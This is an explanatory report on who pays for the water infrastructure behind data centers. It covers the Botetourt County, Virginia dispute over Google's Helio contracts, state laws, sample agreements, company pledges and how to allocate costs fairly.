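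Residents who followed the news had a good idea of the numbers anyway, because Cardinal News had reported them from a draft in July. The county administrator had emailed the draft to a Cardinal News reporter, according to The Roanoke Rambler's *Water Authority Seeks Emergency Appeal Pause As Clock Ticks*. Yet the county told the Rambler it had no records of a data center's potential water use.

Henri Gendreau, the Rambler's founder, went to court in October to get the full contracts. He argued the case himself at first, and the filing fee was $86. The Authority and Helio signed their contract on October 14, two days before the hearing.

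On November 5, Judge Leisa Ciaffone ordered the Authority to release the contracts. She found that Google didn't own the water figures, so they weren't "proprietary" under Virginia's public records law. McEvoy had testified that the Authority would publish Google's actual use once the company became a customer. Ciaffone wrote that giving people the information "when the ink is dry on the deal is useless."

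The Authority asked for a pause while it appealed, but the state appeals court declined twice. The Authority released the contracts on February 23, 2026, eight days before a scheduled hearing on whether to hold McEvoy in contempt, according to The Roanoke Rambler's *Water Authority Releases Google Data Center Records Ahead of Scheduled Contempt Hearing*. That was five and a half months after the vote. The figures in the contracts matched those in the draft.

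In July, the Western Virginia Water Authority disclosed in *A Message for Our Customers* (2026) that it had rejected a proposal in 2024 to supply the project with 10–11 million gallons of water a day, more than half of what Carvins Cove can reliably supply. The refusal suggests that the Authority bargained hard, but residents learned of it only two years later.

The ruling may not prevent a similar dispute elsewhere, because a circuit court's decision doesn't bind other Virginia judges. McEvoy told JoJack in February that he still wanted the appeals court to decide the question, since the Authority signs NDAs a couple of times a year. Gendreau's lawyers planned to ask the court to dismiss the appeal.

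### The vote that a judge voided

Botetourt County's own performance agreement with Helio, which covers investment, jobs and taxes, has since faced more serious problems. On June 24, 2025, the county's supervisors met in private for more than an hour. Their agenda listed general topics, such as land and unannounced businesses, that Virginia law allows officials to discuss in closed session. When they returned, the chair introduced "walk-on item number one," an item added at the meeting, and they unanimously approved the agreement without discussing it.

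A local landowner sued in November 2026, and three weeks later a judge voided the vote, according to All Virginia News' *Botetourt board closed session on Greenfield land, secret businesses before deal vote* (2026). The judge found that the supervisors had agreed to the resolution in private and hadn't told the public what they were voting on. The county argued that a public presentation about three hours after the vote was enough. The judge called this "a tortured reading" of the law, according to a news report quoted in Virginia Coalition for Open Government's *Transparency News, 11/24/26* (2026).

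The secrecy was supposed to help attract the $3 billion project, but it led to a ruling that has stopped construction. The judge ordered the county to undo everything it had done under the agreement and barred Helio from building under it. The county can hold a proper public hearing and vote again, and it said on the day of the ruling that it was considering its options. The Authority's board approved the water contracts separately, so it isn't clear how the ruling affects them.

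### What to find out before the vote

A resident or council member needs at least seven facts to judge a water deal. The contracts in The Dalles and Botetourt County reveal only some of them.

| Fact | The Dalles, Google's 2021 agreement | Botetourt County, Helio's 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | Confidential | At most 2 MGD; possibly 8 MGD later |
| Average demand | Past annual totals available since 2022; request for new buildings confidential | Not stated |
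| Spare capacity | Staff gave figures for the aquifer and new wells | Not stated |
| Operating costs | City runs the works; Google pays regular rates, minus capital charges on the works it donated | Authority maintains the system; Helio pays published rates |
| Minimum payments | None | None |
| Drought priority | None | Same drought plan as other customers |
| Guarantees | One-year contractor's warranty on the works | Security for construction; no parent-company guarantee |

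Only the first two facts could plausibly reveal anything about a company's technology. The other five are about the utility or the deal's terms, so officials have little reason to keep them secret even if they accept the company's argument about competition. The municipal authority in Middlesex Township, Pennsylvania, for example, disclosed how much spare capacity it had.

The main figure missing from Helio's contract is average demand, and WSLS reported the 2 MGD limit as the data centers' initial daily use. Helio and the Authority are supposed to meet every six months to discuss topics like maximum flow and seasonal changes. Those meetings could produce a realistic estimate of average demand, but the confidentiality clause may cover what Helio says in them.

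The contract also gives the Authority little protection if Google changes its plans. McEvoy has said the biggest risk is that nobody builds the data centers and the Authority's customers have to pay for a new water source. Yet if Helio drops the project, either side can end the contract without paying an exit fee. Another clause generally stops the two sides from suing each other for lost revenue. Helio can also transfer the contract to an affiliated company without the Authority's consent, so residents should ask what assets that company would have.

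The drought terms look clear but may be hard to apply. The Authority's drought plan has voluntary, mandatory and emergency stages for all customers, but the Authority has never had to use it. The contract acknowledges that Google needs "continuous evaporative cooling" to protect its equipment but doesn't require Helio to have a backup, so residents could ask how the data centers would keep running if the Authority ordered a cut in water use.

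Residents need to see any tax agreement as well as the water contract. In The Dalles, Google signed its tax deal the day after the council approved the water deal, and Mays said the two "were closely related," Ehrlich reports. The versions residents see should be final. For Project Jupiter in New Mexico, county commissioners approved drafts.

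## What do laws, pledges and model contracts require data centers to pay?

US law generally lets a utility charge a data center for the costs it causes. Few state laws require utilities to do so for water, so local officials mostly decide this in their contracts with data centers.

### What a utility can lawfully charge

The usual starting point is that the data center pays its pro rata share of the cost. The US Supreme Court also limits what a government can demand from a landowner in return for permission to build. The demand must be clearly linked to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida landowner wanted to build on 3.7 acres. The local water agency told him to shrink the project or pay to improve public wetlands several miles away, and denied the permit when he refused. The Court ruled that these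 limits apply to demands for money as well as land, even if the owner refuses the demand.

*Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) concerned a fee that a county had set in advance. George Sheetz had to pay $23,420 toward roads before he could put a prefabricated home on his land in California. The Court held unanimously that a fee isn't exempt from the test just because legislators set it. It didn't decide how closely a standard fee has to match the effects of each project.

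A city that requires a $30 million payment for water infrastructure as a condition of a building permit therefore needs an engineering study showing that the data center causes costs of about that size. The city would have more trouble defending a demand for a $30 million recreation center. Ordinary water bills are user fees, which *Koontz* did not restrict. Connection charges are harder to classify, because a customer pays them for a service but often can't build without it. A company that willingly signs a contract has a much weaker case than one that was denied a permit for refusing to pay.

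Utilities also generally have to treat similar customers alike. They can put data centers in a separate class if high peak demand makes data centers more expensive to serve, but not simply because the companies are rich. California is stricter than most states because its constitution limits a water charge to the proportional cost of serving the property. A utility can still recover the full cost of the capacity a data center reserves, as long as it can show how it calculated the charge.

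### Kentucky's failed bill

Kentucky's House Bill 593 would have barred municipal utilities from charging their other water and sewer customers for "serving or constructing any new infrastructure to serve a data center." This clause was in both the bill as introduced, Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to data centers* (2026), and the version the House passed, Kentucky General Assembly's *HB 593* (2026).

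The clause clearly covers construction, and the word "serving" probably extends it to running costs. It doesn't mention replacement. It may cover only some new water sources. A wellfield dug for a data center would count, but the new source in Botetourt County, Virginia, might not, because Google would use the old reservoir and the new source would serve everyone else. The clause doesn't require anyone to disclose water use.

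A similar section for state-regulated utilities protects only other customer *classes*. If such a utility put a data center in its industrial class, the factories in that class could still have to pay part of the cost.

The bill was much more detailed about electricity. A data center would have had to pay an application fee of at least $75,000, pay for studies of its effect on the system, and prepay the estimated capital cost of serving it. The bill would have required water utilities to protect other customers without providing for any of these payments. If a data center closed while a water utility still owed money on its pipes, the utility couldn't have passed the debt to other customers and might have had no one else to charge.

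The House passed the bill 90–8 on March 4, 2026, but it stalled in a Senate committee at the end of the month, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 593* (2026). Supporters then added its language to another bill. WKYU's *Kentucky data center regulations stripped from bill as legislative session closes* (2026) reports that a House committee removed it on April 15, the last day of the session. The state's largest electric utility had opposed the measure because it wanted more freedom to set rates for large customers. The protection for water customers therefore seems to have failed because of a dispute about electricity.

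### What states have enacted

Thirteen states had enacted laws on data center water use by June 2026, according to testimony summarized in the Colorado General Assembly's *Discussion on Large Load Data Center Water Use* (2026). Most of the laws on record require disclosure or limit how data centers use water. The laws about who pays mainly concern the electric grid.

The South Dakota Legislature's *Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens* requires a data center to reimburse its electricity provider for all the costs it causes, including those that remain if it leaves or sharply reduces its demand. The act has no such reimbursement rule for water, but the operator must tell local water providers how much it expects to use, and each provider must state in writing whether the supply is sufficient.

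Tennessee's law does not cover water, although the bill as introduced would have made data centers pay for all the utility infrastructure they need. Tennessee General Assembly's *Amendment No. 1 to HB1847* (2026) replaced that text with one about "electrical infrastructure." Debtwire Municipals' *State-level data center acts 2026* (2026) lists the introduced version as the law.

The table covers eight states whose laws deal with water. It draws on Debtwire Municipals' list, the Western States Water Council's *State Legislative Approaches to Data Centers* (2026) and, for California, Maxwell's *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* (2026). Published summaries of these laws include no requirement that data centers pay to build, run or replace public water infrastructure, or to find a new supply.

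| State | Limits or reviews | Disclosure of water use |
|---|---|---|
| California | Additional environmental review | Operators must disclose it |
| Florida | Reclaimed water where it is available and practical; hearing before a water permit | Through the permit process |
| Idaho | Closed-loop cooling, or water from a public system | None |
| Nebraska | None | Annual report to the state |
| Oklahoma | Groundwater cooling counts as waste unless the system uses little water | None |
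| South Dakota | Local providers assess the supply; state can cap use | Public report twice a year |
| Utah | None | Estimate before construction, then annual public reports |
| Virginia | Localities can require a study of effects on water | Monthly volumes from water suppliers, starting in 2027 |

Some of these laws could add to a city's costs. Idaho's law protects farmers and other holders of water rights by steering data centers that use evaporative cooling toward municipal systems. Cities would then need enough capacity to serve those data centers, and the law doesn't specify who pays for that capacity.

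Florida's law took effect on July 1, 2026. It requires data centers to use reclaimed water only where a suitable source and adequate pipes already exist, according to Florida State University College of Law's *Water*. A company therefore doesn't have to build a missing pipe, whereas the developer in King George County, Virginia, would have to build one if it wanted reclaimed water.

The disclosure rules also tend to omit peak demand, which determines how much capacity a utility has to build. South Dakota's reports contain average use. Virginia's monthly figures will be more informative, but a monthly total can still hide a spike in use during a week of extreme heat. One version of a bill in the Vermont General Assembly, *An act relating to sustainable data center deployment* (2026), would require data centers to report their peak daily use and itemize their payments toward shared infrastructure.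 Residents could then compare what a company pays with the capacity it needs.

Utah fines operators $100 a day, or $36,500 a year, for failing to comply. A large company that wants to keep its water use private can easily afford that.

A bill in the North Carolina General Assembly goes furthest on cost. It would require large data centers to buy water and sewer service at full marginal cost, meaning all the additional cost of serving them, including expanding the system. Other customers would be "held harmless." The price would cover construction and running costs, and probably new supply, but whether it covered replacement would depend on how the utility calculates marginal cost.

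In early December 2026, Democratic Representative Debbie Dingell introduced a bill in Congress that would create a federal permit for data centers and make it depend partly on developers covering the costs of their projects. The bill, which has not become law, would also require developers to disclose their expected demand and let residents comment before the government decided on a permit, according to *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills* (Edwards, 2026).

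### Botetourt's policy and New Albany's sample agreement

Local governments can act without waiting for a state law. In February 2026, Botetourt County officials proposed a policy that would make developers pay for the mains, pump stations, tanks and other off-site infrastructure their projects require. According to WSLS, a developer could also pay for a larger system than it needs and recover part of the cost from later developers.

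Suppose a data center needs 2 million gallons of water a day and the county wants a $10 million main that can carry 5 million. The company's pro rata share is $4 million. If it pays the full $10 million, later developers would repay it up to $6 million as they connect. The company, rather than the county, bears the risk that they never do. The repayment also makes the charge easier to defend in court, because the company isn't meant to bear the whole cost permanently.

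The policy's value to Botetourt depends mostly on whether "off-site works" include a new water source, for which the county could owe $200 million or more. County attorney Michael Lockaby told the supervisors that the county's water agreement would require a major user such as Google to help fund a new supply if its use created the need. But Google's subsidiary hasn't promised in the signed contracts to pay for one.

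If the supervisors vote again on the investment agreement that a judge voided in November, they could ask for a commitment on the new source first.

New Albany, Ohio, offers other towns a sample water agreement through its *Data Center Toolkit*. The template, *Memorandum of Understanding Between the City of XXX, Ohio and (Company)*, has a blank date in 2023. It helps with scheduling by requiring a company to give 36 months' notice before each new phase and state how much water and sewer service it will need. The two sides must meet within 30 days.

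The sample agreement would be a poor model for most towns on payment. Its main binding clause commits the city to provide a daily volume of water and sewer service at the edge of the site. Under the same clause, the company "will not be responsible" for extending lines to the site or for other off-site public works. The sample leaves rates to a later contract and has no minimum payment, guarantee or exit fee. Its 36-month notice isn't binding.

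According to the City of New Albany's *Resident Questions*, the city doesn't run a water utility and gets its service from Columbus, which may explain some of this. A town with its own treatment plant that copied the template could commit itself to building millions of dollars' worth of infrastructure before agreeing on a price. The template does require the city's finance director to certify that the money for the city's obligations is available or being collected, which might at least make a council notice the cost.

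### What community benefit agreements say about water

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer agrees to make payments or meet conditions for the place that hosts its project. *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), a guide for local governments from the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organization, compares ten such agreements. The comparison lists ten places, although the guide's introductory blurb gives the number as eight, the count in an earlier article, *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*.

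The sample is small and mixed. The federation obtained nine of the ten through public records requests. It calls all ten executed, but notes that parts of the St. Louis agreement may still be under negotiation, and its source for Warrenton, Missouri, is a cost-benefit analysis. Most of the documents are development or tax agreements under other names.

Six of the ten have terms on water use, compared with nine that deal with taxes. Only three, as the federation describes them, clearly make the developer pay for public water infrastructure:

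- **Festus, Missouri:** the developer pays the whole cost of water and sewer improvements, but a later plan will settle the details.
- **St. Louis, Missouri:** the developer pays for the project's effects on public water infrastructure. This is a condition of its land-use permit, not a term of the benefit agreement.
- **Frederick County, Maryland:** the county builds a reclaimed-water system for cooling, and the developer reimburses the cost.

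El Paso, Texas, deals with water in a separate contract with its utility, so the true number could be four.

Frederick County's terms are the most complete. The new system could supply up to 5.3 MGD of cooling water. The developer can draw up to 1.5 MGD of drinking water until the system is working, then up to 0.3 MGD, which frees 1.2 MGD for other customers. The developer also pays standard connection fees. The county must help secure stored water for times when the Potomac River runs low, but it doesn't guarantee an uninterrupted supply. The federation doesn't say who pays to run or replace the system.

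Cedar Rapids, Iowa, took on more of the cost. The city designs, builds and pays for the public works, and the developer covers land rights. The company will pay $18 million into a community fund over the life of the project, and the city expects to return about $529 million of the company's property tax.

Other agreements limit water use, which can protect a town better than a payment. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, caps its project at 20,000 gallons a day. Pima County, Arizona, requires air cooling in an agreement that probably concerns Project Blue, the campus Tucson refused to supply with water. But the Pima agreement rules out specific performance, a court order to do what a contract promises. The county could therefore have trouble using the agreement to stop the developer from switching to evaporative cooling.

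The federation also reviewed 42 local ordinances and ballot measures in 24 states, 33 of them from 2026, though it doesn't present the list as exhaustive. Fourteen pause new data centers, and 23 are zoning rules, many of which require a special permit and a public hearing. A zoning rule can require a developer to meet cooling conditions before building, but a town still needs a contract to set payments, deadlines and security.

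Water utilities told the federation that they lacked standard reports from individual sites, which would let them compare actual use with what a company promised. The federation suggests that agreements require reports in gallons and set out what happens when a data center needs more than its average daily use. A limit on peak daily use would be safer than the federation's advice to prefer closed-loop cooling, because the limit applies to any design and Masanet warns that some closed systems also evaporate water.

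### What company pledges are worth

Microsoft announced its Community-First Infrastructure initiative in January 2026. Of the five commitments listed on Microsoft's *Ohio* page, the one to "pay our way" is about electricity prices. For water, the company promises to minimize its use and replenish more than it uses. Replenishment can help a river or aquifer, but it doesn't fund treatment plants.

A town usually can't enforce a public pledge like this, because the company hasn't agreed to it in exchange for anything and hasn't promised a definite sum to a particular utility. The company can also revise it later. Microsoft's contracts would still require it to pay for the recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, and to use air cooling in two buildings in Goodyear, Arizona, even if it dropped the initiative.

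Google has similarly promised to take full responsibility for its infrastructure in Botetourt. The enforceable part of that promise is its subsidiary's contract to fund studies and build the infrastructure for the first phase.

Pledges can still help in negotiations. A council can ask a company to write its pledge into the water contract, with a sum, a deadline and a guarantee from the parent company, and a company that intends to keep the pledge has little reason to refuse.

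### Should the data center pay for everything?

The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the technology industry, wants cities to require much more. Its *Require Data Centers to Pay for All Upfront Infrastructure Costs* proposes that a data center cover the full estimated cost of public infrastructure "related to its water usage." A town could apply this simple rule without waiting for a full rate study.

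But it suggests an annual fee, which might not arrive before construction. The utility might still have to borrow, and would be left with the debt if the company closed the site. A fee based on estimates also needs a later adjustment for overruns. The money would go into a fund for local water infrastructure, conservation and drought projects, but a city that made the fee a condition of a permit would have to show how it relates to the data center's own effects.

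The main objection is that a company could pay for infrastructure that mostly serves other people. In Newton County, Georgia, Meta's added demand might take 15 percent of the $125 million plant expansion, which would make its pro rata share about $19 million. The full $125 million is more than six times that. AI Now's phrase "related to its water usage" could allow for a pro rata share, but the proposal doesn't explain how to divide the cost of a shared project.

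Tennessee's law requiring data centers to pay for electrical upgrades lets a utility spread some of the cost among all customers if an upgrade also benefits them or replaces old equipment, according to Lawrenceburg Now's *New Tennessee law requires data centers to pay*. Some Democrats voted against the bill because of this exception. Their concern is reasonable and applies to water too, because almost any new pipe benefits other customers. A utility can prevent abuse by dividing the cost according to the peak capacity each customer reserves.

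That method fails when a data center uses up the existing supply and everyone else has to pay for a new one. Suppose a town would have needed a $100 million plant in 15 years, but a data center takes its spare capacity and the town has to build now. The data center uses no water from the new plant, so its share of the plant's capacity is zero. Yet building 15 years early costs the town about $44 million in today's money at a 4 percent discount rate. If construction prices rise by 3.3 percent a year, the later plant would have been more expensive, and building early costs about $10 million. The fair charge depends on a forecast of construction prices, so the town and the company should agree on how to calculate it before the company reserves the water.
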